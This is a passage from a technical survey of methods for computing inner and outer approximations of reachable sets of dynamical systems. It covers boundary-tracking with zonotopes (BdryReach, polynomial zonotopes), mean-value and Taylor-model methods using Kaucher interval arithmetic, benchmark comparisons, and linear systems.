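Random zonotopes give no guarantee for the worst case, so researchers have also looked for fast algorithms with a provable limit on the loss. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that either finds a point of the inner zonotope outside the containing set or reports that the zonotope fits after shrinking by a factor proportional to √(d/log d), where d is the dimension. Earlier polynomial-time methods had a factor that grew with the square root of the number of generators. No polynomial-time method can improve on the new factor by more than a constant if it can only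 test whether individual points belong to the containing set. The algorithm is randomised and may wrongly report containment with a small probability that the user chooses, whereas a solution to Sadraddini and Tedrake's linear constraints proves containment.

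## Following the boundary of the initial set

For a differential equation without uncertain inputs, an inner method can prove a whole region reachable at once. It needs only an outer approximation of where the boundary of the initial set goes and one state known to be reachable.

### Why boundaries move to boundaries

If a system follows x′ = f(x) and f is locally Lipschitz, every state on the boundary of the reachable set R(t) started on the boundary of the initial set X₀. Locally Lipschitz means that within any bounded region, the values of f at two states differ by at most a constant times the distance between the states. Exactly one trajectory then passes through each state, so two different starts never arrive at the same state at the same time, and running an end point backward in time recovers its start. The map from starts to end points and its inverse are both continuous, which makes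 the map a *homeomorphism*. As *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (2022) notes, a homeomorphism between closed and bounded sets in n-dimensional space carries boundary onto boundary and interior onto interior.

An initial state in the interior of X₀ has a small ball of other initial states around it. The flow can bend and stretch this ball but can't fold or flatten it, so reachable states still surround the end point.

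The boundary argument can fail without these conditions. If the water level in a draining tank obeys x′ = −√x, f is not Lipschitz at zero, and trajectories can merge. A level of 0.25 reaches zero at time 1 and a level of 1 reaches it at time 2, so by time 2 all levels that started between them are also zero. The trajectories must also exist until time t. Under x′ = x², a trajectory that starts at 1 grows without limit as time approaches 1. Discrete-time systems can fold a set even if their maps are smooth. For example, x ↦ x² maps [−1, 1] to [0, 1], and the new boundary point 0 comes from the middle of the original interval. Neural networks can also fold or flatten their input sets, so the boundary argument applies to a network only where its map is a homeomorphism.

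### One reachable state is enough

Let B be an outer approximation of the states reached at time t from the boundary of X₀. B then contains the boundary of R(t). Take a region C that doesn't touch B and is connected, meaning that a path inside C joins any two of its points. If C contained both a reachable and an unreachable state, the path between them would cross the boundary of R(t), which lies in B. So if one state in C is reachable, all of C is. Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám proved this in *Under-approximate Flowpipes for Non-linear Continuous Systems* (2014), and Kochdumper and Althoff base their method on it.

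The argument replaces most of the inner problem with outer computations, for which good tools exist. If B is thicker than necessary, C is smaller but still correct. The method also avoids the seams that come from splitting the initial set, because it splits only the boundary, and the outer approximations of neighbouring pieces overlap.

### Extracting and splitting the boundary

Ren and colleagues implement the idea with zonotopes in the tool BdryReach. It divides time into steps of length h and computes an inner approximation Uₖ after each step, starting with U₀ = X₀. Since Uₖ lies inside R(kh), every state the system reaches from Uₖ after a further time h lies inside R((k + 1)h).

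Each step begins by finding the flat faces of the zonotope Uₖ. In n dimensions, any n − 1 independent generators span a hyperplane, and Uₖ has two opposite faces parallel to it. To locate them, the algorithm computes a vector v perpendicular to the hyperplane. Generators g with v·g = 0 lie in the faces. Starting from the centre of Uₖ, the algorithm adds each remaining generator if v·g is positive and subtracts it if v·g is negative, which gives the centre of one face. Reversing the signs gives the centre of the other.

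For example, the earlier hexagon has centre (0, 0) and generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The generator (1, 0) is perpendicular to (0, 1), and both other generators have a positive dot product with (0, 1). Adding those two generators to the centre gives (1, 2), the midpoint of the top side, which runs from (0, 2) to (2, 2). Subtracting them from the centre gives (−1, −2), the midpoint of the bottom side.

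Smaller pieces of boundary have tighter outer approximations, so the next step is to split the faces. The faces of a zonotope are also zonotopes. Cutting a zonotope in half along a generator often produces overlapping halves, so the same states are processed twice. Ren and colleagues' tiling algorithm avoids the overlap by sliding the faces on one side of the zonotope along a generator. The moving faces sweep out new zonotopes, leaving a zonotope with one fewer generator.

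If a face of a three-dimensional zonotope is the hexagon above, the algorithm can slide its left and bottom sides along (1, 1) until they meet at right angles at the origin. The sides sweep out two parallelograms and leave the square [0, 2] × [0, 2]. Each of the three pieces has area 4, which adds up to the hexagon's area of 12. The algorithm can stop after any slide, so the user can limit the number of pieces. For boxes and parallelograms, the algorithm has no generator to remove, and an ordinary grid is enough.

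### Contracting the outer approximation

BdryReach next computes an outer zonotope for the states reached from Uₖ after time h, and another for each piece of the boundary. The first zonotope is too large to be an inner approximation, so the tool contracts it until it no longer intersects any of the boundary images.

For each boundary image, BdryReach goes through the generators of the candidate zonotope. For each generator, it solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest coefficient α for which the candidate still meets the boundary image. It removes the range between these values, plus a small margin, from [−1, 1] and keeps the longer of the two remaining intervals. It then adjusts the centre and the generator to match that interval. If the linear programs have no solution, the candidate already misses this image, and BdryReach moves on to the next. The margin keeps the two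 sets apart, and it must also be large enough to cover the solver's floating-point error.

The order in which the tool processes the generators can greatly affect how much of the outer zonotope remains. In an example from the paper, the outer zonotope is the square [0, 2] × [0, 2], and a boundary image covers the strip [−0.2, 2.2] × [−0.2, 0.2] along its bottom. The vertical generator meets the strip only for α between −1 and −0.8. Cutting this range with a margin of 0.01 leaves [0, 2] × [0.21, 2], almost 90% of the square. But the horizontal generator meets the strip for every α from −1 to 1, so starting with it would delete that generator and reduce the square to a vertical line segment. The tool therefore starts with the generators closest to perpendicular to the boundary image.

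### Running the centre backward

The contracted zonotope is connected and does not intersect the boundary, but it could still lie entirely outside the reachable set. To rule this out, BdryReach runs the zonotope's centre backward for time h under x′ = −f(x) and computes an outer approximation of where it ends. If this approximation lies inside Uₖ, the centre is reachable from Uₖ, and the whole zonotope becomes Uₖ₊₁. The tool checks this containment using Sadraddini and Tedrake's sufficient condition for zonotopes.

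Without this step, the method could return a set of unreachable states. Suppose the true reachable set is [−1, 1], the outer approximation is [−1.2, 4], and the boundary images are [−1.1, −0.9] and [0.9, 1.1]. Ignoring the margin, removing the image around 1 leaves [−1.2, 0.9] and [1.1, 4]. The contraction keeps the longer piece, [1.1, 4], which also doesn't intersect the image around −1. This piece passes every test so far, but none of its states are reachable. Running the system backward from its centre, 2.55, gives a state outside Uₖ, so the last step rejects the piece.

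An outer approximation this lopsided would be unusual, but curved reachable sets create the same risk. If the reachable set is a crescent, any convex set that contains it also contains the empty space between the tips. A candidate in that space can avoid the boundary without containing a reachable state.

The last step can also reject a correct candidate if the outer approximation of the centre's starting point is too wide to fit inside Uₖ, so a rejection doesn't prove the candidate wrong. The test would work equally well with any other point of the candidate in place of its centre.

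### Polytopes and polynomial zonotopes

BdryReach follows the outline of Xue, She and Easwaran's 2016 method, which represents inner approximations as polytopes. ASAG-ISCAS's *XSE2016CAV*, the documentation of a later implementation, lists two tolerances for the method, one for sampling the boundary and one for the backward check. The method covers the boundary with many small boxes, computes an outer box for the image of each, and wraps a convex polytope around all the images. A linear program for each image then determines how far the polytope has to shrink. All the faces move inward by the same amount, so a bulge in the boundary on one side reduces accuracy on every side. BdryReach, by contrast, can shorten one generator without changing the others.

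The number of boxes needed to cover the boundary grows exponentially with the dimension. Using smaller boxes gives a larger inner approximation but takes longer to compute. Smaller time steps don't always help, because each step starts from the previous inner set and loses a little more of the reachable set. For a three-variable Lotka–Volterra system, which models interacting species, five steps of length 0.5 gave a worse inner approximation than one step of length 2.5.

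Kochdumper and Althoff avoid both the boxes and the chain of inner sets by using polynomial zonotopes. An ordinary zonotope multiplies each generator by its own factor, a coefficient between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope can also multiply generators by products and powers of factors, so the set can be curved and non-convex.

Some of the factors keep track of where each trajectory started. In one two-variable example, the initial set is the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], and α₁ and α₂ are the coordinates of the start. At time 1, the outer approximation consists of the points

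(6.39, 5.60) + (1.06, 0.08)α₁ + (0.50, 0.92)α₂ + smaller terms,

where the smaller terms include two more factors that account for errors. Setting α₂ = 1 gives an outer approximation of the image of the square's top edge, without a new reachability computation. For an initial box in n dimensions, 2n such substitutions cover the whole boundary.

The method then shrinks the ranges of the factors until the set no longer overlaps any of the boundary images. For each image, it finds a box containing the factor values that cause an overlap, then cuts the range of one factor to exclude that box. In the example, four cuts reduce α₁ to [−0.84, 0.84] and α₂ to [−0.84, 0.85]. As in BdryReach, the centre must then reach the initial set when integrated backward in time. Kochdumper and Althoff point out that an ordinary simulation is not enough for a formal proof, because the integration must also bound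 its numerical error.

If the number of factors grows in proportion to the number of variables n, the running time grows at most like n⁵·⁵, so doubling n can multiply it by about 45. This is far slower than exponential growth, but the paper covers only box-shaped initial sets, while BdryReach accepts any zonotope.

Chen and colleagues describe the inner approximation by polynomial inequalities instead of enclosing the boundary in this way, because they found that the boundary is often complex and requires a fine subdivision. Such a set may consist of several pieces, so they must prove that it is connected before they can apply the argument. They do so by looking for a point from which a straight line to any other point of the set stays within the set. Zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes and convex polytopes are always connected, so they need no such proof.

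Kochdumper and Althoff compared their results with those that Chen and colleagues had published for five systems. Their width ratio was higher on four of them, including 0.89 against 0.25 for a seven-variable biological system and 0.73 against 0.5 for the Rössler system, a standard example of chaos. It was lower on a four-variable Lotka–Volterra system, at 0.32 against 0.4. Kochdumper and Althoff used boxes that enclosed the other paper's smaller initial sets, which made their task harder. The running times came from different machines.

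### Benchmarks in two to twelve dimensions

Ren and colleagues compared BdryReach with the polynomial-zonotope method implemented in CORA, a widely used toolbox for reachability analysis. Their seven benchmarks include an oscillating electrical machine (ElectroOsc) and networks of six and twelve water tanks. The table gives the width ratios and running times, along with BdryReach's ratio for a second run over a longer time.

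| System | Variables | Ratio, BdryReach | Ratio, CORA | Seconds, BdryReach | Seconds, CORA | Ratio over longer time, BdryReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElectroOsc | 2 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 24 | 37 | 0.90 |
| Rössler | 3 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 28 | 37 | 0.60 |
| Lotka–Volterra | 4 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 10 | 335 | 0.62 |
| Tank6 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 51 | 201 | 0.65 |
| Biological system I | 7 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 2 | 126 | 0.41 |
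| Biological system II | 9 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 72 | 188 | 0.66 |
| Tank12 | 12 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 236 | 1,835 | 0.49 |

BdryReach was faster than CORA on all seven systems and more accurate on all but Rössler, where CORA was slightly more accurate. On Tank12, BdryReach achieved a ratio of 0.77 in about an eighth of the time CORA took to achieve 0.56. The longer runs were 1.2 to 6.5 times as long as the first ones, and CORA returned no inner approximation for any of them.

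The difference widened when Ren and colleagues made the initial box for Tank6 two and a half times as wide. BdryReach's ratio fell from 0.82 to 0.60, while CORA's fell from 0.63 to 0.13. This is probably because the polynomial-zonotope method derives all its boundary images from one outer approximation of the whole initial set. The error terms of that approximation grow with the size of the set and the length of the run, and they thicken every boundary image. BdryReach computes separate outer approximations for small pieces of the boundary, which keeps the images thinner.

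The developers of BdryReach ran the comparison themselves, and someone more familiar with CORA might have found better settings for it. BdryReach uses C++ libraries, while Kochdumper and Althoff's implementation runs in MATLAB, so part of the difference in speed may come from the software rather than the method. The ratios also depend on a box around simulated end points, and two of the systems give an idea of how much this matters. For Rössler and Lotka–Volterra, Kochdumper and Althoff had used the same initial boxes and times but divided by the width of a computed outer approximation. They reported 0.73 and 0.32, where Ren and colleagues report 0.78 and 0.34 for CORA. The smaller reference box may explain the increase, although the settings could also have differed. The discrepancy is much smaller than BdryReach's lead on Lotka–Volterra but larger than CORA's lead on Rössler.

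*Efficient space-time discretizations for tracking the boundaries of reachable sets* (2025) belongs to a separate line of work on differential inclusions, in which the rate of change at each state can take any value from a given set. Methods in this line of work track the boundary on a grid.

### Many faces and uncertain inputs

BdryReach has to list every face of a zonotope. A box in twelve dimensions has only 24, but a zonotope with twice as many generators can have almost five million. Even if BdryReach starts from a box, the outer approximations introduce new generators to account for errors. The contraction step often deletes generators, which helps keep the number of faces down, but it isn't guaranteed to delete enough.

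The relative saving from splitting only the boundary also shrinks as the dimension grows. Dividing a box into k parts along each axis gives kⁿ pieces, while dividing its faces equally finely gives 2n·kⁿ⁻¹. With ten parts per axis, the boundary has 40 pieces in two dimensions, compared with 100 for the whole box. In twelve dimensions, the boundary has 2.4 times as many pieces as the box. Each boundary piece is flat, which makes its image easier to enclose tightly, but a fine subdivision is impractical in high dimensions either way.

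Uncertain inputs cause a more basic problem, because the system no longer has a single flow. For any fixed input signal, the boundary of the initial set still maps to the boundary of the set reached under that input. *Over- and Under-Approximating Reachable Sets for Perturbed Delay Differential Equations* (2018) proves this even for systems whose rate of change depends on past states, provided the delay meets a certain condition. But the full reachable set combines the end points for all possible inputs, so a trajectory that starts on the boundary of the initial set can end deep inside the reachable set.

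For x′ = w, with initial states in [−1, 1] and w anywhere in [−0.5, 0.5], the reachable set at time 1 is [−1.5, 1.5]. The initial state 1 can end anywhere in [0.5, 1.5], and −1 anywhere in [−1.5, −0.5]. Removing both ranges leaves only the states between −0.5 and 0.5, a third of the true width, even though every computation is exact. If w can range over [−1, 1], the two ranges cover the whole reachable set and nothing is left.

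An unknown input that stays constant is easier to handle. Treating it as an extra state variable with zero rate of change restores a single flow but adds a dimension. Dropping that variable from the resulting inner approximation leaves states that the system can reach for at least one value of the input.

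## Mean-value and Taylor-model methods with generalized intervals

Bounds on derivatives can also prove that states are reachable. If a function's derivative is at least 3 throughout an interval of length 1, the function rises by at least 3 and takes every value in between. Goubault and Putot used this observation to develop a family of inner methods that don't need to follow a boundary. These methods require only outer bounds on the function and its derivatives, which also give an outer approximation.

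### Intervals with reversed bounds

The methods use generalized intervals, whose bounds may be in either order. An interval such as [2, 3] is *proper*, and its reverse, [3, 2], is *improper*. Both cover the same numbers, but the order determines how to read an equation f(x) = z. A proper interval for the input x means "for all x", and an improper one means "there exists an x". For the result z, a proper interval means "there exists" and an improper one means "for all". The "for all" parts always come before the "there exists" parts.

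If every interval is improper, the equation means that for all z there exists an x with f(x) = z, so the interval for z is an inner approximation of the range of f. If every interval is proper, it means that for all x there exists a z with f(x) = z, so the interval for z is an outer approximation.

Kaucher arithmetic extends ordinary interval arithmetic to improper intervals. It adds two intervals by summing their first bounds and summing their second bounds.

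- [0, 1] + [0, 3] = [0, 4]: every x and y have a sum between 0 and 4.
- [1, 0] + [3, 0] = [4, 0]: every number between 0 and 4 is the sum of some x and some y.
- [0, 1] + [3, 0] = [3, 1]: for every z between 1 and 3 and every x, some y satisfies x + y = z.

This arithmetic can give wrong answers if a variable occurs more than once, as Goubault and Putot (2019) explain in *Inner and Outer Reachability for the Verification of Control Systems*. Take f(x) = x² − x with x between 2 and 3, whose true range is [2, 6]. The improper interval [3, 2] gives [9, 4] − [3, 2] = [7, 1], which would mean that f takes every value between 1 and 7. The arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as separate variables, so it gets the value 1 from 4 − 3, which would require x to be 2 and 3 at once.

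### Bounds from the derivative

The mean-value theorem avoids this problem. Let x range over an interval with centre c and radius r. For every x in it, there is a point ξ between c and x with

f(x) = f(c) + f′(ξ)(x − c).

Suppose the absolute value of the derivative always lies between m and M. Since x is at most r away from c, f(x) is at most Mr away from f(c), which gives the outer approximation. For the inner approximation, suppose m is greater than zero. A continuous derivative then can't change sign. If it is positive, f is at least f(c) + mr at the right end of the interval and at most f(c) − mr at the left end. A continuous function takes every value in between, and the same argument works for a negative derivative. Together,

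[f(c) − mr, f(c) + mr] ⊆ range of f ⊆ [f(c) − Mr, f(c) + Mr].

For x² − x on [2, 3], the centre is 2.5, the radius is 0.5 and f(2.5) = 3.75. The derivative 2x − 1 lies between 3 and 5. The inner approximation is therefore 3.75 ± 1.5, or [2.25, 5.25], and the outer approximation is 3.75 ± 2.5, or [1.25, 6.25].

Kaucher arithmetic produces both results from a single formula, f(2.5) + [3, 5]·(x − 2.5), where f(2.5) = 3.75. With the proper interval x = [2, 3], the formula gives [1.25, 6.25]. With the improper interval x = [3, 2], the last factor becomes [0.5, −0.5], and Kaucher multiplication by a positive interval then uses the smallest derivative, 3, instead of the largest, 5. The product is [1.5, −1.5], and adding 3.75 to both bounds gives [5.25, 2.25].

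The reversed bounds show that the result is an inner approximation. If the calculation gives a proper interval instead, we can conclude nothing from it about which values f takes.

The width ratio in this example is m/M = 3/5. On the shorter interval [2.25, 2.75], the derivative varies between 3.5 and 4.5, and the ratio rises to 0.78. As the interval shrinks around a point where the derivative isn't zero, the ratio approaches 1.

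If the derivative may be zero, m is zero and the inner approximation shrinks to the single point f(c). For example, on [0, 1], x² − x falls to −0.25 at the centre and rises again, so its true range is [−0.25, 0]. The formula gives the inner approximation {−0.25} and the outer approximation [−0.75, 0.25]. Discarding all but [0.75, 1], where the derivative is at least 0.5, enlarges the inner approximation to about [−0.17, −0.05], which covers half of [−0.25, 0].

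A computer can usually evaluate f(c) only to within some error. If f(c) is known to lie in [u, v], the inner approximation has to be [v − mr, u + mr], which is empty when v − u > 2mr.

When a function has several inputs, each input contributes its own term. For the product xy, with x between 3 and 5 and y between 1 and 3, the value at the centre is 8. The derivative with respect to x is y, which lies between 1 and 3, and the derivative with respect to y is x, which lies between 3 and 5. Both radii are 1, so the inner approximation is 8 ± (1 + 3) = [4, 12] and the outer approximation is 8 ± (3 + 5) = [0, 16]. Moving one input at a time improves both. If y moves first, x stays at 4, so the derivative with respect to y is exactly 4. The approximations become 8 ± 5 = [3, 13] and 8 ± 7 = [1, 15], compared with a true range of [3, 15].

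### One "there exists" variable for each output

For functions with several outputs, separately computed inner ranges don't form an inner box, as the rotating square showed. Goubault and Putot solve this by assigning each input to exactly one output. The input is a "there exists" variable for that output and a "for all" variable for every other output.

Suppose there are two inputs and two outputs, with x₁ assigned to the first output and x₂ to the second. The method proves that, for any target (z₁, z₂) in the output box, for every x₂ some x₁ makes the first output equal z₁, and for every x₁ some x₂ makes the second output equal z₂. If both choices vary continuously, they define a continuous map from the input box into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this map has a fixed point (x₁, x₂), which produces both target values.

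The bounds change accordingly. An input assigned to an output widens its inner range by the smallest absolute derivative times the radius. Every other input narrows the range by the *largest* absolute derivative times the radius, because the assigned inputs must be able to compensate for it. (The same rule handles disturbances that no one controls.)

Goubault and Putot's lecture notes, *Inner- and outer-approximation of general quantified expressions*, include the function

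(5x₁² + x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4, x₁² + 5x₂² − 2x₁x₂ − 4),

with both inputs between 0.9 and 1.1. At the centre, both outputs are zero. Each output changes at a rate between 6.8 and 9.2 with its own input and at a rate of at most 0.4 with the other. The inner range of each output taken alone is ±0.68. For the joint inner box, each range has to shrink by 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, which leaves the square [−0.64, 0.64] × [−0.64, 0.64].

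If there are more inputs than outputs, the assignment affects the result. Take another function from the lecture notes,

(2 + 2x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄, −1 − x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + 5x₄),

and let all four inputs vary freely between −1 and 1. Assigning x₄ to the second output and the other inputs to the first gives the inner box [−3, 7] × [−3, 1], of area 40. Moving x₂ to the second output gives [−1, 5] × [−5, 3], of area 48. Assigning only x₁ to the first output gives an empty box, because x₁ can't compensate for x₃. Two outputs and four inputs allow 16 assignments, and the number doubles with each additional input.

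### Skewing the box

The assignment fails when two inputs affect an output about equally. In the earlier example (2x₁² − x₁x₂ − 1, x₁² + x₂² − 2), with both inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, the second output changes at a rate between 1.8 and 2.2 with respect to either input. Whichever input is assigned to this output widens its range by 0.18, but the other input narrows it by 0.22, so no inner box remains.

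*Preconditioning* multiplies the function by a matrix C so that each output depends mainly on one input. A natural choice for C is the inverse of the matrix at the centre of the computed derivative bounds. In this example, that central matrix has rows (3, −1) and (2, 2). After multiplication by its inverse, each output changes with its own input at a rate between 0.85 and 1.15, and with the other input at a rate of at most 0.05. The method can now prove that the transformed function covers a box with half-widths 0.08 and 0.085. Undoing the transformation turns this box into a parallelogram inside the original image, with an area of about 0.22, or 68% of the true image's area.

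Preconditioning doesn't help when the derivatives vary too much over the input box. In one example with two outputs, Goubault and Putot got an empty joint inner set from the mean-value method even with preconditioning. They got a non-empty set by subdividing the input box, and a very similar one by adding second-order terms.

### Rings and second-order terms

Dividing the input box into separate pieces leaves gaps between their inner approximations. Goubault and Putot instead divide it into nested rings around the centre. From the inner edge of each ring to its outer edge, the function changes by at least the smallest derivative in that ring times the ring's thickness. The sum of these minimum changes replaces mr. The number of rings doesn't have to grow with the number of inputs, unlike the number of pieces in an ordinary grid.

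For x² − x on [2, 3], two rings divide each half of the interval into two pieces of length 0.25. The smallest derivatives are 3.5 near the centre and 3 near the edges, so the inner approximation is 3.75 ± 0.25·(3.5 + 3) = [2.125, 5.375]. More rings bring it closer to [2, 5.5] but never beyond, because the result is always symmetric about 3.75 and [2, 5.5] is the largest such symmetric interval in the true range.

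The steps can be added together only if the derivative keeps the same sign from the centre to the edge. Goubault and Putot state the formula with absolute values, so a program has to check the sign separately. Without this check, using two rings for x² − x on [0, 1] would give the inner approximation [−0.375, −0.125], although the function never falls below −0.25.

Each ring also needs its own derivative bounds, but the program can compute them all from a single evaluation in affine arithmetic, which writes each quantity as a linear expression in unknowns between −1 and 1. For x₁ and x₂ between 0.9 and 1.1, the derivative 4x₁ − 2x₂ becomes 2 + 0.4ε₁ − 0.2ε₂, which lies between 1.4 and 2.6. In the innermost of ten rings, ε₁ and ε₂ lie between −0.1 and 0.1, so the derivative lies between 1.94 and 2.06.

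A second-order method keeps the linear part of the function and treats the rest as an error. For x² − x,

f(x) = 3.75 + 4(x − 2.5) + (x − 2.5)².

On [2, 3], the linear part covers [1.75, 5.75] exactly, and the last term lies between 0 and 0.25. Adding the two ranges gives the outer approximation [1.75, 6]. A value z belongs to the inner approximation if the linear part takes the value z − b for *every* b between 0 and 0.25, which gives [2, 5.75]. As with the unknown error e(x) earlier, Brouwer's theorem then guarantees that some x produces z exactly.

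| Method for x² − x on [2, 3] | Inner approximation | Outer approximation | Width ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean value | [2.25, 5.25] | [1.25, 6.25] | 0.60 |
| Two rings | [2.125, 5.375] | [1.375, 6.125] | 0.68 |
| Ten rings | [2.025, 5.475] | [1.475, 6.025] | 0.76 |
| Second order | [2, 5.75] | [1.75, 6] | 0.88 |

The second-order method does best here because its result doesn't have to be symmetric about f(c). In Goubault and Putot's example, x³ + x² + x + 1 on [−0.25, 0.25], the true range is 0.53 wide. The second-order inner approximation is 0.39 wide, compared with 0.25 for the mean-value method. Part of that difference comes from a loose bound on the derivative; with exact bounds, the mean-value method would give 0.34.

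### From functions to differential equations

For a differential equation x′ = f(x), the function of interest maps each start to the state at time t. It rarely has a formula, but the mean-value method needs only bounds on one trajectory and on the Jacobian J, the matrix of derivatives of the end state with respect to the start. The Jacobian obeys a differential equation of its own,

J′(t) = Df(x(t))·J(t),

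where Df is the matrix of derivatives of f, and J(0) is the identity matrix. Existing outer methods can therefore bound J in the same way as the state.

Goubault, Mullier and colleagues had already combined Kaucher arithmetic with affine forms for this purpose in *Inner Approximated Reachability Analysis*. In *Forward inner-approximated reachability of non-linear continuous systems*, Goubault and Putot (2017) used Taylor models, each a polynomial with an interval that bounds its error.

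1. Find a rough box that contains all trajectories during the step. One can guess a box, check that integrating the equation over it doesn't lead outside it, and enlarge the box if the check fails.
2. Expand the solution as a Taylor polynomial in time. The last coefficient depends on an unknown point of the trajectory, so evaluate it over the whole rough box.
3. Compute such expansions for the trajectory that starts at the centre of the initial set, for all trajectories together, and for the Jacobian.
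4. Insert the bounds on the centre's trajectory and the Jacobian into the mean-value formula to get the inner approximation.
5. Start the next step from the outer bounds at the end of this one.

In this example, x′ = −x, the initial value lies between 1 and 2, and a single step covers one unit of time. A trajectory that starts at 1 stays between 0 and 1. Its third-order expansion at time 1 is 1 − 1 + 1/2 − s/6, where s is an unknown number between 0 and 1, so the trajectory ends between 1/3 and 1/2. The Jacobian obeys the same equation and has the same bounds. The trajectory that starts at the centre, 1.5, ends between 0.5 and 0.75.

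The inner approximation is therefore [0.75 − 0.5/3, 0.5 + 0.5/3], or about [0.58, 0.67], and the outer one is [0.25, 1]. The true reachable set is about [0.37, 0.74]. A fifth-order expansion gives an inner approximation of about [0.38, 0.73] and an outer one of about [0.36, 0.75], which raises the ratio of inner to outer width from 0.11 to 0.91.

The next step isn't computed from the inner approximation, so the inner approximation's own conservatism doesn't build up over time. The wrapping effect can still loosen the outer bounds, which shrinks the inner approximation. Goubault and Putot suggest using the distance between the two approximations to decide when to shorten the time steps or raise the order.

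### Running times and accuracy

In 2019, Goubault and Putot applied the method to a car whose controller accelerates it towards a reference position. The initial position and speed and two controller parameters were uncertain. The analysis used third-order Taylor models and took one second to cover five units of time. The outer approximation proved that the car's position stays below 1. The inner approximation proved that some combination of parameters and initial values brings it to at least 0.95 by time 4.

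A harder test modeled a small quadrotor taking off, using 14 nonlinear equations. Its initial altitude and two of its rotation rates were uncertain. For five seconds of flight, computing the outer approximation alone took 6.3 seconds, while computing both the outer and inner approximations took 996 seconds. Unlike outer bounds on the state, the inner approximation requires the Jacobian.

In their 2021 paper, Goubault and Putot compared the two ways of chaining steps described earlier on discrete-time systems. The first computes each inner set from the previous one, and the second treats all the steps as a single function. On a three-variable epidemic model, the first took 0.05 seconds for 60 steps. When one variable started at exactly zero, the initial set had no interior, and only the second produced non-empty results.

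The difference was larger for a five-variable model of honeybees choosing a nest site. Computing each set from the previous one took 1.7 seconds for 1,500 steps, but the inner approximation soon became empty, and the outer one grew much wider after 800 steps. The second way took 57 seconds and kept the inner and outer ranges of every variable close together. An older method that computes only outer approximations had taken 81 seconds and produced much wider ranges. The inner ranges are for one variable at a time, so they don't prove that the system can reach every combination of values. Goubault and Putot plot the accuracy but don't report width ratios, so it is hard to compare with other methods.

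### Running the Taylor model backward

Chen and colleagues also use Taylor models, but to approximate the backward flow, which maps a state at time t to the initial point it came from. They describe the initial set by polynomial inequalities p(x) ≤ 0, so a state is reachable at time t exactly when its initial point satisfies all of them. Substituting a Taylor model of the backward flow into p gives a polynomial q with an error between ℓ and u. The outer approximation consists of the states with q(x) + ℓ ≤ 0, and the candidate for the inner approximation consists of those with q(x) + u ≤ 0.

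Suppose x′ = −x has initial states between 1 and 2, and a Taylor model estimates that a state x at time 1 started at 2.718x, with an error of at most 0.01. Every state with 2.718x between 1.01 and 1.99 then started between 1 and 2, which gives an inner approximation of about [0.372, 0.732]. Allowing 2.718x to lie between 0.99 and 2.01 gives the outer approximation [0.364, 0.740].

Chen and colleagues reuse the forward Taylor model for the backward computation, because a separate backward computation from an outer approximation of the end states would be slow and inaccurate. Replacing t by −t in the forward polynomial gives the backward polynomial, and the backward error interval is the same as the forward one except possibly for its sign. They then chain the backward models from the last time step to the first. For a two-variable jet engine model at time 0.04, the constants in the inner and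 outer inequalities differed by about two millionths.

The inequalities for the candidate hold only for states that the Taylor model covers, but the candidate may contain states outside that region. Chen and colleagues therefore apply the boundary argument, which requires the candidate to be connected and to contain a reachable state.

A constraint solver is used to prove that straight lines from a chosen centre point stay inside the candidate. It searches for a point on the surface q(x) + u = 0 where moving away from the centre does not increase q. If no such point exists for any of the inequalities, the candidate is connected. As in BdryReach, running the dynamics backward from the centre then shows whether the centre is reachable. Goubault and Putot note that the constraint solving scales poorly with the number of dimensions.

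Chen and colleagues tested nine systems, each once with a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent) and once with an ellipsoid as the initial set. They computed the widths conservatively, as a certified gap requires, and reported approximate width ratios along the coordinate axes. The table shows some of the results.

| System | Variables | End time | Ratio, simplex | Ratio, ellipsoid |
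|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Jet engine | 2 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
| Rössler | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Rössler | 3 | 1.6 | failed | failed |
| Lorenz | 3 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Lorenz | 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| Biological system | 7 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

On the two chaotic systems, Rössler and Lorenz, a slightly longer run ruined the result. Running times across all tests ranged from 16 seconds to more than ten minutes.

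The backward method can represent curved sets directly, and its initial set can be any bounded, connected set described by polynomial inequalities. Goubault and Putot's forward method gives only ranges, boxes and parallelograms, but it needs neither a constraint solver nor a proof of connectedness. Chen and colleagues did not compare their method with Goubault and Mullier's because the latter was too recent.

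### Zonotopes instead of boxes

*Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* (2023) extends the forward method to questions in which "for all" and "there exists" alternate in any order. Goubault and Putot published further versions in 2024 and 2026.

The lecture notes also outline replacing the boxes with zonotopes. A "there exists" variable enlarges the set by a Minkowski sum, and a "for all" variable shrinks it by a Minkowski difference. This method tracks how each input affects all the outputs together, so it doesn't have to assign each input to a single output. In the linear example with four free inputs, the Minkowski sums give the exact image, a zonotope of area 164, while the better of the two inner boxes has area 48. Minkowski differences are harder because in three or more dimensions the difference of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope. The method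 then approximates the difference by a zonotope, which keeps the computation time polynomial.

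## Ellipsoids and zonotopes for linear and linearized systems

Inner methods for linear systems do not need boundary images or bounds on derivatives, because the reachable set is the sum of two simpler sets. The main task is to approximate this sum from inside with a shape that a computer can store.

### The reachable set as a sum

Consider the system x′ = Ax + u, where A is a constant matrix, the start lies in X₀ and the input u can take any value in U at any moment. Without inputs, a start x₀ moves to exp(tA)x₀ by time t. The matrix exponential exp(tA) is the infinite sum I + tA + (tA)²/2 + …, where I is the identity matrix. The inputs add their accumulated effect, so

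R(t) = exp(tA)X₀ ⊕ { ∫₀ᵗ exp((t − s)A) u(s) ds : u(s) ∈ U for every s from 0 to t }.

If X₀ and U are convex, so is R(t). For any two trajectories, the average of their starting points lies in X₀, and the average of their inputs at each moment lies in U. Because the equation is linear, the trajectory with this averaged start and input ends halfway between the other two. Weighted averages reach every other point on the line segment between the two end points.

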